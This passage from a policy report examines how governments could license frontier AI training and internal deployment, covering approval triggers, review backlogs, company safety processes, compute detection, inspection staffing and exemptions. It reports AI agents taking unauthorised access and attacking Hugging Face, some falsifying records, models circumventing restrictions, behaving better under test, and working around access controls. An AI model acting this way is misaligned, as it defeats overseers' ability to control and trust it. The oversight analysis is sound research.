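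Access to company code or training systems is easier to date, because somebody has to grant it. But an engineer could keep the model in a sealed environment and copy code it has written by hand into the program that will train the next model, so that its work is used in training without the model having access. If the law counted such copying as access, almost any use by a programmer would need approval. A company also shouldn't need official permission to let a model book meeting rooms. Covino and colleagues want Congress to ask the industry which internal systems would, if compromised, let a model influence the training, evaluation or safety testing of a future one. That would be a sensible dividing line, and the law could require approval only for access to those systems.

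The narrowest option is to require permission before a model may start training runs itself. This would directly target the feedback loop in AI research, but companies could avoid the requirement by having an employee approve each run with little review. If a model proposes 200 experiments in an eight-hour day and an employee approves them all, the employee has less than two and a half minutes for each, but formally a person started every one. The law would also need a minimum size for the runs it covers, because otherwise it would apply even when a model trains a tiny network to test an idea.

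Giving a model access to the systems that shape later models looks like the best main trigger for approval, because the company grants that access on a particular day and it covers much of the research loop. A capability threshold could then determine which models the law covers, provided it was low enough that underestimating one model would rarely matter. Even this combination might not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because the agents behind it were being tested and took access nobody had given them.

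### From application to expiry

Suppose a developer wants 500 engineers to use a new model to write code and run experiments. Its application would list those uses, the systems the model could access, and the people who can change its instructions.

Testers would measure dangerous abilities such as hacking, with the filters off if any staff will have an unrestricted version. They would also look for covert misbehaviour, which Stix and colleagues want companies to test for before using a highly advanced model internally. A tester might set a task that is easier to finish by getting round a restriction, then check whether the model does so and whether it reports doing so. OpenAI tests for failures of this kind before its staff use a model. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI also replays records of past work in Codex, its coding tool, to measure how a model usually behaves in ordinary use. Other tests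 measure how easily people can monitor the model, because a model that plans to cheat is easier to catch if it writes out the plan in its reasoning.

Such tests can miss a lot. OpenAI found that its existing tests had not captured how a long-running model behaved once a limited number of staff used it. The model kept trying to get round restrictions where earlier models would have stopped, and sometimes each step looked acceptable but the whole sequence did not. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test, a problem covered in OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026). The company combines fixed tests with monitoring of real use and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour.

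The developer would then write a safety case for the stated uses. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, describes what a safety case could contain when a model has wide access to sensitive systems. At first, the developer may be able to show that the model is too weak to sabotage anything unnoticed. As models improve, the safety case must rely more on restricted access, code review, monitoring and evidence that the model is not inclined to deceive people. Anthropic adds that AI systems may eventually do much of the research behind a risk assessment. Reviewers would then have to consider whether a model had manipulated the evidence about itself.

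If the officials were satisfied, the permit would list the systems the model could use and the staff who could use it. Stix and colleagues recommend several levels of access, based on what each person needs and perhaps on security clearance. OpenAI discovered its long-running model's faults through limited use, so a cautious permit might start with 50 engineers for two weeks and extend to all 500 if the monitors found nothing serious. The permit could expire after six months, when the developer would have to show that its argument still held.

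Some changes would require a new review before then, such as new tools, the removal of a safeguard, a serious incident or a large gain in ability. Anthropic's policy has a similar rule for its own reporting. When a new model is "significantly more capable" than those in its last report, the company must publish a discussion of how the risks have changed, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, a set of notes by an outside writer. Somebody has to decide what "significantly" means, and a numerical threshold would help only if the law also specified which version to compare against. Suppose the law requires a new review after a 10% gain on an agreed test, and each version scores 2% higher than the one before. No version would reach the threshold when compared with its predecessor, but the fifth update would score about 10.4% higher than the version officials reviewed (1.02^5 ≈ 1.104).

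### Twenty-six versions a year

A developer that makes a new internal version every two weeks makes 26 a year. If officials review them one at a time and take 30 days for each, they need 780 days to review them all and will have finished only 12 by the end of the year. The last version, ready on about day 350, gets its decision on day 780, more than 14 months later.

Hiring enough reviewers for three teams to work in parallel would clear the queue, but every version would still wait 30 days, and by then the developer would have made two newer ones. One team could keep up with this developer if it spent only 14 days on each review, but METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks. Two weeks might be enough for a small change to a familiar model, but probably not for a new one.

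The other solution is to approve something that changes less often than the model. The table is based on three assumptions: the developer trains two new base models a year, it uses its models for four broad kinds of work, and reviewing a whole safety system takes three times as long as reviewing a model.

| What officials approve | Reviews a year | Days of review | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
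| Every version | 26 | 780 | Staff have moved on before the decision arrives |
| A class of models | 2 | 60 | Later training can change how a model behaves |
| A range of uses | 4 | 120 | A much stronger model inherits the permission |
| The company's safety system | 1 | 90 | The system may work worse in practice than on paper |

A class of models could include every version built from the same base model. Anthropic suggests that a developer could provide one analysis for a broad category of models instead of one for each release. But versions with the same base can behave very differently. For example, during one of OpenAI's training runs in 2026, agents became more likely to probe systems outside their task. The permit would therefore need to set limits for each version to meet on standard tests, and the developer would have to bring any version that failed back for review.

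Approving a range of uses works best when the uses limit the risk. Officials might allow any model to draft code if it has no access to training systems and an engineer reads the code before running it. A stronger model would still be more dangerous in that role, since it could hide a flaw that the engineer wouldn't notice. Engineers who come to trust a model may also read its code less carefully.

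If officials approved the company's safety system, they would examine its tests, monitors and decision rules, and the company would then clear each version itself. This would avoid most of the delay, but the company would be judging its own models. Officials reviewing OpenAI's procedures in the spring of 2026 might also have approved monitors that nobody had switched on for the cyber tests. Officials would need to check the system in operation as well as the documents describing it.

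These approaches can be combined. The agency could approve the safety system once a year and separately review each new base model and each extension of access to the systems that shape later models. In a year with two of each, the system would take 90 days to review and the individual reviews would take 120, for a total of 210. One team could manage that, and routine updates would not have to wait.

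### What companies already check

OpenAI has an internal process that resembles approval. Its November 2026 document requires a safety review of a model and its safeguards before the model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. 日本時事新聞 reports that once staff have access, the company monitors everything its frontier models do, especially for attempts to send data or secrets to unauthorized places. OpenAI generally requires employees who use Codex to run a program that checks for risky actions and refers them to the user.

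OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, can review the decision to move a model to the next stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees it. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, which the company began rewriting in August 2026, lets management reject the group's recommendations. The framework also requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the Critical level, whether or not the company plans to deploy it.

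There is some evidence that these bodies use their powers. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, quotes testimony from the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that it had twice formally requested a delay of models. Those requests concerned releases, and the best evidence for internal use is OpenAI's decision to suspend staff access to its long-running model. Before restoring access, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and found that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions. The company judged the missed actions to be minor.

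OpenAI published that account on 20 July 2026, reporting no serious circumvention of its safeguards since staff regained access. The next day it announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Both statements could be true, because the first was about monitored staff use and the attack came from tests the company was not monitoring. A government that approved only staff use would miss such tests too.

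Anthropic's policy relies more on regular reports. It has a separate risk category for models that a company depends on heavily and gives wide access, because they could tamper with their successors' training or with the evidence about their safety. Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all its critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by employees or models. According to its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic publishes a system card with each release and a risk report every three to six months. If a new version appeared every two weeks, each risk report would have to cover six to thirteen versions.

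That publication describes what Anthropic's models did during tests and internal use despite the company's precautions. For example, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee. Anthropic found minimal harm in the cases it had identified. They show that permission to use a model is a weak safeguard unless the developer also limits what the model can reach.

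Both companies have also begun to give outside evaluators access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access like an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, that will examine the company's models, safeguards and monitoring. Such evaluators may come to understand a company's models better than a new government agency could. But the companies invited them and still decide whether to use a model.

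### Proposals without a veto

In work published by the safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix and colleagues recommend that each company formalise this kind of oversight. It would set up a team to supervise internal use, and a board to oversee its decisions and enforce its safety policies. Before staff began using a highly advanced model, the company would write a system card covering its abilities, test results and safeguards, and share it with cleared employees and the relevant government agencies. It would also agree emergency plans with the government in case these measures failed.

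All of this is addressed to companies, but Stix and colleagues say that reflects the limited scope of their work, not a view about where governments should eventually intervene. They suggest that a government could offer access to energy and better security in return for information about internal models. This might persuade a company short of electricity, but a company that valued secrecy more could decline, and officials would probably need its information most.

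In their memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, Covino and colleagues would apply the existing voluntary framework of Executive Order 14409 when a developer deploys a model internally, so that it also covered models with no planned release. Because the framework is voluntary, staff could keep using a model while officials tested it, so a backlog would do less damage than under an approval rule. The framework would also give less protection than an approval rule, since harm could happen before the tests were finished. It is for models with advanced cyber abilities, so it might not cover a model whose main strength was AI research.

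Covino and colleagues also want a common standard for reporting the risks of internal models, built around means, motives and opportunities, which correspond roughly to a model's abilities, tendencies and access. This division is useful for re-review because a company can change one without changing the others. Connecting an unchanged model to the training cluster, for example, gives it a new opportunity that a capability score would not reflect. The memo goes further and calls for compulsory safety cases before high-stakes deployment, but it does not specify who would judge them or what would happen if one were inadequate.

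### What a veto would add

Anthropic itself makes part of the argument for approval. Its policy says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which arguments are adequate. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following those recommendations by itself. If a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. An approval rule would bind every developer in a country, so none would lose ground to a domestic competitor by being careful.

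Requiring approval would also let a government agency, rather than the companies, decide how much risk is acceptable. Twelve companies have published safety frameworks, and Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) observe that new laws increasingly use these documents to hold the companies to account. An agency with a veto could refuse a model that the company's management wanted to use.

Officials with a veto would still rely mostly on the company's own test results unless they had their own testers or findings from groups such as METR, and OpenAI's experience suggests that some faults appear only once a model is in use. Requiring approval for routine updates would therefore add little besides delay. Approval would be more useful when a company wants to give a new base model access to the systems that train and test its successors. Those decisions are rare enough to review properly, and a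 mistake could affect every later model.

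## What the government would have to monitor

To enforce any of these approval rules, officials would have to find every large training run, check that each declared run was what the developer claimed, and know how staff used the finished model. Finding large runs is the easiest of these tasks because they need buildings, chips and a lot of electricity. Checking what those chips are computing is harder, and outsiders can see almost nothing of how a company uses a model internally.

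### Finding large training runs

Epoch AI, a private research group, already maps many of the places where a large run could happen, and its coverage has grown quickly. Its database started with 13 large American sites and about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. In September 2026 it covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of capacity, according to *AI data centers*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* put the share at 46% by 3 December, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 79%.

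Epoch AI works mainly from satellite images, permits and company statements. AI data centres produce so much heat that most have cooling equipment outside, where analysts can count the fans and estimate how much computing a building can support. At a Google building in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), which almost exactly matched a permit. The estimates are usually rougher. Epoch AI expects its figure for a site's computing power supply to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

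The largest operating site in November 2026 was the Anthropic–Amazon data centre at New Carlisle, which had about 1,037 MW of power for its computing hardware, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Colossus 2 had about 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had about 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. The largest site's power capacity has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and Microsoft's site in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 MW in 2028.

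A single training run becomes harder to pick out as data centres grow, even though the buildings become easier to find. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) estimates that a server draws about 1 kilowatt (kW) for each H100, a common AI chip made by Nvidia. Ten thousand H100s, enough to reach 10^26 FLOP within months, would need 10 MW, or 1% of New Carlisle's supply. A satellite image cannot show what those chips are doing, or even which company is renting them.

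Officials would therefore need business records too. Chip makers know how many chips they have sold and to whom, so a regulator could compare sales with the chips it had located and ask about the difference. Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, know which customers use the most. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates their billing records as usable now, because they show the type of chip, the hours of use and how the chips are networked. Mandatory identity checks on customers could follow soon. But a developer with its own data centre has no cloud bill, and a customer can divide its work among several providers. Tamper-resistant counters inside the chips could fill both gaps, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take four more years for enough chips to have them.

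The US government briefly collected some of this information. By late January 2024, the Commerce Department had begun requiring the reports that the 2023 presidential order called for, according to LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*. President Trump revoked the order a year later. Ansari points out that the American, European and British arrangements all relied on companies' own figures for computation, which none of the governments had an independent technical way to check.

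Someone trying to avoid the rules could spread a training run across many small clusters of chips. Parshall studied whether electricity records would reveal them. A cluster of 16 H100s, the largest that one proposed treaty would leave unregistered, uses about 26 kW including cooling, as much as 20 American households. It also runs all night, when most businesses are closed, so it would stand out if it had its own meter. Sacramento's electricity company has flagged customers for averaging more than 3.8 kW. A cluster that shares a meter with a large factory would be much harder to find. In many of Parshall's scenarios, inspectors would have to make about 30,000 visits a year, similar to the current number of American workplace safety inspections.

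Licensing the leading developers would not require a search on that scale, though a ban on all large runs might. The leading developers are few and well known, and training secretly across a network of small clusters would be slow and legally risky for them.

### Checking a declared run

If a developer has permission for one training run and says its other chips are only answering customers' questions, the regulator would want to know whether those chips are also training a model. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips log their activity for inspectors to analyse later. Researchers have since tested several ways to check without relying on the developer's word, most of them in 2026.

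Training uses power in a recognisable pattern, because the chips repeat a cycle of processing data, exchanging results and updating the weights. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, looked for this pattern in readings that chips already report, such as power, temperature and memory use. Their program identified training with 98.2% accuracy across nine types of chip, but was less accurate when they disguised the training. It also works only if the operator cannot alter the readings, and preventing that would require new security features in the hardware.

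An inspector could avoid that problem by using separate equipment. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around a chip's power cables and distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy, though they tested only one chip. An inspector would need physical access to the hardware and probably a permanent presence on site.

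*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a system that records the current a chip draws during permitted work and raises an alarm when the current departs from that recording. The system caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. This test also used one chip, running a model with 168 million parameters, about a thousandth the size of the example model in the discussion of compute thresholds. If the operator corrupts the original recording, the alarm can fail without anyone noticing.

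Putting one power meter on a whole building would be much simpler. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, found that such a meter could detect at least 96% of undisguised training. The most effective disguise they tried escaped detection over a full day in at most 13% of cases. In small experiments, it increased the computation needed roughly two- to threefold or more. But they simulated the data centre's power use, so nobody knows whether the method would work as well in a real one.

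Frontier developers openly train models all the time, so a regulator would often need to know how much computation went into training, not just whether training took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work a power meter could fail to rule out:

β = largest hidden computation consistent with the readings ÷ the machine's full capacity for declared work

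On Nvidia's A100 chips, β was 1.16 in the worst case, so an inspector with only the readings could not rule out hidden work exceeding the machine's entire declared capacity. This is because the energy needed for each operation varies and hidden work can use a faster number format. When the inspector could rerun the declared work and impose other restrictions, β fell to 0.059. At a site capable of 10^27 FLOP over the period, that would still leave 5.9 × 10^25 FLOP unaccounted for, more than half of a run at the 10^26 threshold.

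Records of the training itself could provide more detail. In the system described by Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, a program takes a short fingerprint of the weights and data at every update and adds it to a chain of records that the developer cannot later change. A verifier then reruns some updates chosen at random and compares the results. If a fraction p of the updates is rerun and k of them are false, the chance of missing every false one is:

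(1 − p)^k

Rerunning 1% of updates would miss a developer that falsified 500 of them about 0.7% of the time, but it would miss one that falsified a single update 99% of the time. Liu and Sharma designed the fingerprints to make small, isolated changes difficult. Their system, built to make research reproducible, slowed training by up to 19% on a model with 2 billion parameters, the largest they tried. It can certify the run that the developer recorded, but it can't show whether there was another run on different chips.

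The government would need other evidence to cover those chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all the data that enters or leaves a data centre, so that inspectors could replay the work elsewhere. This would make it harder to smuggle out a secretly trained model but would not directly prevent the training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) combines checks on the chips, sensors outside them and information from staff, including whistleblowers.

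Most of this research assumes an operator, perhaps a foreign state, that will work hard to deceive the inspector. A domestic regulator has an easier task because it can search offices, fine the company and question employees under oath. Today's technical methods could help it decide where to look more closely, but they are not yet good enough to certify a frontier training run on their own.

### Knowing how staff use a model

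Officials could not determine what a model was being used for even with a perfect power meter, because the same chips may run the same model to answer a customer or to design the company's next model. Kwon and Casper point out that staff use gets no public scrutiny, so information about it comes out only when the company discloses it.

One proposal is that a law could apply once a company has used more than a set amount of computation to run an internal model. This threshold would be harder to manipulate than a vague phrase like "extensive use", but it might be a poor measure of danger, since a coordinated attack can use very little computation.

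The useful evidence is in the company's own logs, which can record who started a job, which version of the model ran, what it could access and what it did. The logs would need to be protected from tampering by the models as well as by managers, since some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack had experimented with falsifying records. They would also be too long to read in full. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts after its 2026 incidents. An inspector reading one transcript a minute, for 220 eight-hour days a year, would need more than 4,500 years to finish them.

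Inspectors would depend on automated searches and on the company's own monitors. In October 2026, METR found gaps in one large developer's monitoring of its own agents.

Employees may know about uses that don't appear in the logs. California's SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel for reporting concerns and protects staff who are responsible for managing the most serious risks. Kwon and Casper think insiders may be the only reliable source of information about violations. But an engineer would have to recognise the violation and be willing to risk their career by reporting it.

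### Who would inspect

American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, with real-time access to monitoring data. An inspector based at an AI developer could see when permissions change, question engineers the same day and attend the meeting where managers decide whether to restart a test. However, inspectors who spend years in one company may start to share its assumptions. They would also have fewer agreed standards to apply than nuclear inspectors, who can check a reactor against set limits for temperature and pressure. Nobody has agreed how much unexplained behaviour is acceptable in an AI agent.

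Periodic audits cost less and let specialists examine a system in depth, but an internal model may change many times between audits.

Automated reporting is much faster. A company's software could notify officials whenever a model gained access to a training system, a job exceeded a set size or someone switched off a monitor. The software would report only the events its designers had thought of, and officials would have to check that it worked. Still, an alert in July that the monitors were off during OpenAI's cyber tests would probably have been more useful than a long report at the end of the year.

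The government could also license private firms to inspect AI developers, as the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act proposes. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to hire an independent verification organisation and give it enough access to judge whether their safety measures were adequate and whether the developers followed them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, would receive the organisation's reports and could revoke its licence.

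Private verifiers could pay competitive salaries and apply what they learned at one developer to the next. But each would depend on its clients for income, and the draft would protect it from claims over losses caused by a model it had audited. The threat of losing its licence would have to be strong enough to keep its audits strict despite both.

For internal use, automated alerts and resident inspectors would work best together, because inspectors could use the alerts to decide where to look. Outside specialists could handle the occasional review of a new base model.

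### How many people it would take

METR's work in 2026 gives some idea of how much staff time a serious review takes. Its assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working for eleven weeks, or about 138 staff-days. For the Hugging Face investigation, three people spent six days at OpenAI's offices, or up to 18 staff-days, not counting analysis and writing. The October review of a developer's monitoring took two people three weeks, or about 30 staff-days.

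The yearly workload is the number of developers times the new base models each one makes per year, the reviews per model and the staff-days per review. The staff-days below come from METR's shorter and longer reviews, and the other figures are assumptions. The high case assumes twelve developers, the number of companies that have published safety frameworks.

| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
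| Developers | 5 | 12 |
| New base models per developer each year | 2 | 4 |
| Reviews per model | 2 | 4 |
| Staff-days per review | 30 | 138 |
| Total staff-days a year | 600 | 26,496 |
| Full-time reviewers, at 220 days each | About 3 | About 120 |

Two reviews would cover training and internal use, while four would also include a check during training and a permit renewal. The low case of three people is probably too optimistic, since a team that small could hardly include experts in hacking, biology, data-centre security and AI research.

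Other duties would add to the total. Placing two resident inspectors at each developer would take 10 to 24 more people. Epoch AI tracked 86 sites in September, and sending two inspectors to each for three days, twice a year, would take 1,032 staff-days, or about five people. Searching for hidden clusters through 30,000 one-day visits by pairs of inspectors would take more than 270 people. If twelve developers each produced a new version every two weeks, and each review took 138 staff-days, the reviews would take nearly 200 people.

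Existing agencies are small compared with what the high case would require. Congress allowed up to $10 million in 2024 for the institute that became CAISI. Britain's better-funded AISI said in 2025 that it had £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. The high case would need roughly that many experts for reviews alone.

The draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, and let it charge fees and pay technical experts above the normal government scale. If each employee cost $400,000 a year, including equipment and overheads, 120 reviewers and 24 resident inspectors would cost about $58 million. The budget could cover that, although CAISI would also have to write standards, test models and license the private verifiers. CAISI would find it harder to hire these people than to pay them, because it would be competing for them with the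 companies it inspected.

Even a well-staffed review may not settle the question. METR's assessment of Anthropic still left a wide range of plausible values for the speed-up.

### Secrets, spies and privacy

An inspector who understands how a company trains its models knows its most valuable secrets. Kwon and Casper accept that developers have good reason to fear leaks to competitors, whether through a security breach or a public records request. They note that banking, nuclear and pharmaceutical regulators have found ways to check companies while keeping commercial information confidential. For AI, this would require secure facilities and staff the companies trust.

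An agency that collected test results, security plans and perhaps weights from every frontier developer would also be an attractive target for foreign spies. It could reduce the danger by examining sensitive material on each company's premises and taking away only its conclusions. But then other officials could not easily recheck the evidence, and a court might find it harder to judge a disputed refusal of approval. An inspector's account on a company's network would give attackers another way in, and officials might misuse the access.

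Physical sensors do not completely avoid these problems. The chip readings that Rahman and Tajdari used do not include weights or training data, but Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that recovered a model's structure and weights, and even text from users, from more detailed physical signals. A probe precise enough to catch disguised training might therefore need as much protection as the model.

Logs of internal use contain employees' questions, unfinished ideas and mistakes, and sometimes customers' data that a model was analysing. Officials could start with records of permissions and actions, and read the content only after an alert or a complaint. This would protect privacy reasonably well, but inspectors would miss any misuse that looked normal in those records. A search for hidden clusters would affect many more people, because officials would study the electricity use of businesses that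 have nothing to do with AI. Parshall notes that American law protects commercial customers from such searches less strongly than it protects households.

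## Exemptions for safety research and small developers

A law requiring approval for training or internal use would also have to specify who is exempt. Safety researchers and small developers have the best claims to an exemption, but both groups are hard to define. A large company can describe much of its work as safety research, and a small developer can build a dangerous model.

### The case for exempting safety research

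Safety researchers often need the models that worry regulators. They can't tell whether a monitoring program catches sabotage unless they try it on a model capable of sabotage. Some build "model organisms", models with a deliberate flaw such as a hidden goal or a tendency to lie, to see whether existing tests detect the flaw. An official who applied the normal standards to a model organism would have to reject it, because its makers designed it to misbehave.

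Waiting for permission also slows these researchers a lot, because their experiments are short and each one depends on the last. Suppose a team plans six two-week experiments. Without approvals, it finishes in 84 days. With a 30-day wait before each experiment, it needs 264 days. A developer that makes a new version every two weeks will have made 18 by then, so the findings may describe a model nobody uses any more. By comparison, a four-month training run that waits 30 days takes only a quarter longer. Experiments meant to make models more capable are often just as short, but some supporters of approval would welcome delays to those experiments.

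Most academic safety research uses far too little computation to need permission under any of the proposed thresholds. An exemption would matter most to safety teams inside frontier developers, who use the same models and chips as their colleagues. Officials would also have the most trouble checking the purpose of these teams' experiments.

### The case for exempting small developers

Small developers object mainly to fixed costs. Suppose an application costs $2 million in testing, legal work and staff time. At an illustrative price of $2 an hour per chip, with the chips running at full speed, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $56 million, so the application adds less than 4%. A run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $5.6 million, so the application adds 36%. The objection is therefore weak for a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which no small company can afford to reach today, and much stronger for ControlAI's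 threshold of 10^25.

Ball and Ramakrishnan add that rules covering only the biggest spenders create less pressure toward a market concentrated in a few companies, and let the government use its scarce expertise where it matters most. Representative Scott Franklin made a similar argument for the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan federal bill, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

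California's legislature was less sure that the exemption would stay safe. In SB 53, it found that lawmakers should avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but that those companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation (AGORA database, *California SB 53*, 2025). Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which he warned could give the public false confidence, according to KQED.

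### How laws and bills measure size

ControlAI's training licence and the Sanders–Casar bill set their thresholds by computation alone. California, New York and Illinois use computation to decide who is a frontier developer, then impose most duties only on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The New York legislature's version had instead covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models, because most AI developers did not yet have significant revenue, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). The final amendment replaced that test with California's revenue threshold, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains.

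The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, classifies developers by both revenue and spending. A developer that has started a training run above 10^26 operations becomes "large" if, over the previous 36 months, it and its affiliates took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It becomes "very large" if it meets both of the higher thresholds, $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

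According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, the bill requires every frontier developer to report serious incidents and to publish a report when it releases a model. Large developers must also register, publish a safety framework that covers internal use, and pay for an annual audit. Very large developers must also hire an independent verification organisation to assess them continuously.

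Three invented developers show how differently these tests work:

- A large company earns $20 billion a year, spends $12 billion a year on AI and trains models with 5 × 10^26 FLOP.
- A university group owns 200 chips. Its largest run uses 5 × 10^23 FLOP, about a month's work for all of them.
- A private laboratory has raised $5 billion from investors and spent $3 billion of it in two years. It has no customers. It has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which its staff use only to automate AI research.

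| Size test | Large company | University group | Laboratory with no products |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI: 10^25 FLOP | Needs a training licence | Needs no training licence | Needs a training licence |
| California, New York, Illinois: 10^26 FLOP, then $500 million annual revenue | All duties | No duties | Basic duties |
| FRONTIER Act: 10^26 FLOP, then revenue and spending | All duties | No duties | Basic duties |
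| New York's earlier version: $100 million spent on computing | All duties | No duties | All duties |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan: $1 billion a year on AI research and development | Covered | Not covered | Covered |

The laboratory escapes the duties that matter most for internal work. In California it would not have to publish a safety framework or send the state summaries of the risks from internal use. It would have to publish a report when it released a model, but it never does. It would still have to report critical safety incidents, though the state defines these very narrowly. The FRONTIER Act would treat the laboratory much the same way despite its $3 billion of spending, and would bar states from closing the gap with their own requirements of this kind.

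The bill's threshold of $50 million in revenue over three years is low enough that the laboratory might cross it by accident. That is less than $17 million a year, and $2 billion in the bank at 4% interest earns $80 million a year. The bill does not define "gross revenues", so a court might have to decide whether interest counts. Even if it does not, a single modest government contract would put the laboratory over the threshold. Under California's law, by contrast, a laboratory that launched its first product in January 2027 and sold $600 million of it by the summer would not become a large developer until January 2028, because the law uses revenue from the previous calendar year.

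California could also treat a university as a large developer because of its total revenue, even if its AI laboratory is small. This could happen if the university group trained a model above 10^26 FLOP and belonged to an institution that earned $2 billion a year from tuition and a hospital. Illinois might not cover a state university at all, because the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* appears to define "person" to include only nongovernmental bodies.

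Many academic groups modify openly available models instead of training their own. California's definition depends on how much computation the developer itself has used or intends to use, so the law would not cover a university group that adjusts a model someone else trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The Illinois and FRONTIER definitions are less clear on this point, and an approval law that copied them might require the group to get a permit for a week's work on that model.

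Of these tests, AI spending gives the most sensible results for the three developers, because it covers the company and the laboratory but not the university. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording would also cover a developer that plans to spend $1 billion this year, so officials could act before its first big training run. But a private laboratory doesn't publish its spending, while tax records show its revenue. The FRONTIER Act also counts money spent on security and evaluation towards its spending threshold, so a developer just below $1 billion could cross it by hiring more safety staff. A law could exclude those costs, but companies would then have a reason to label other spending as safety work.

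### How quickly a small developer catches up

Any fixed size threshold will cover a different set of developers within a few years. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 FLOP today, but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. SB 1047 originally based its threshold on computation alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan recall that its sponsors added a minimum cost of $100 million after critics warned that cheaper computing would bring ordinary companies under the bill.

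Better training methods create the opposite problem by making models below the legal threshold more dangerous. The university group's 200 chips can perform about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, a sixteenth of 10^26. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023, the group could match a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today after four halvings, or 32 months. Training it would then cost about $3.5 million instead of $56 million. If everyone's methods improved two to three times as fast, as Cotra infers for Anthropic, the group would need only 11 to 16 months. Small developers will probably take longer, since many known improvements help large runs most. But when the group caught up, its model would still be far below the threshold.

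The FRONTIER Act would make this harder to correct. It requires officials to review the thresholds at least every two years and consider improvements in training methods, but it only lets them raise the thresholds. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from 2027 and can recommend a change in either direction, though the legislature would have to pass it. New York's final RAISE Act has already dropped one safeguard, the coverage of models distilled from larger ones, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

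Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that rules for big companies may not be enough if dangerous abilities spread widely. They think strict limits on who can possess and use models with those abilities might then be necessary. But they worry about personal liberty and doubt that the limits would work without international cooperation. They have more confidence in strengthening critical infrastructure against attack.

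### How current laws treat research and testing

One of the two research provisions in the EU's AI Act excludes AI systems built and used for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper think this covers model organisms and systems built for studying how models work internally, but not a system that speeds up a company's commercial research. A deliberately deceptive model that a safety team studies in isolation should qualify, but because of the word "sole", it would stop qualifying if engineers also used it to write code for the next product.

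The other provision excludes research, testing and development before a company places a system on the market or puts it into service. Kwon and Casper read this as covering work before any deployment, whether external or internal. On that reading, the Act might not cover a dangerous test of a model that staff do not yet use. However, companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice have accepted some duties during development.

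New York's exemption depends more on who does the work. The New York State Senate's *Section 1426* (2026) exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models. It also exempts Empire AI, a consortium of research institutions that shares computing power, whether or not its work is academic research. Both exemptions apply to the whole RAISE Act, so a university that lost control of a model during a research project would not have to report it under that law. A company could also pay a university to train a model and argue that the university was the developer. California has no equivalent exemption.

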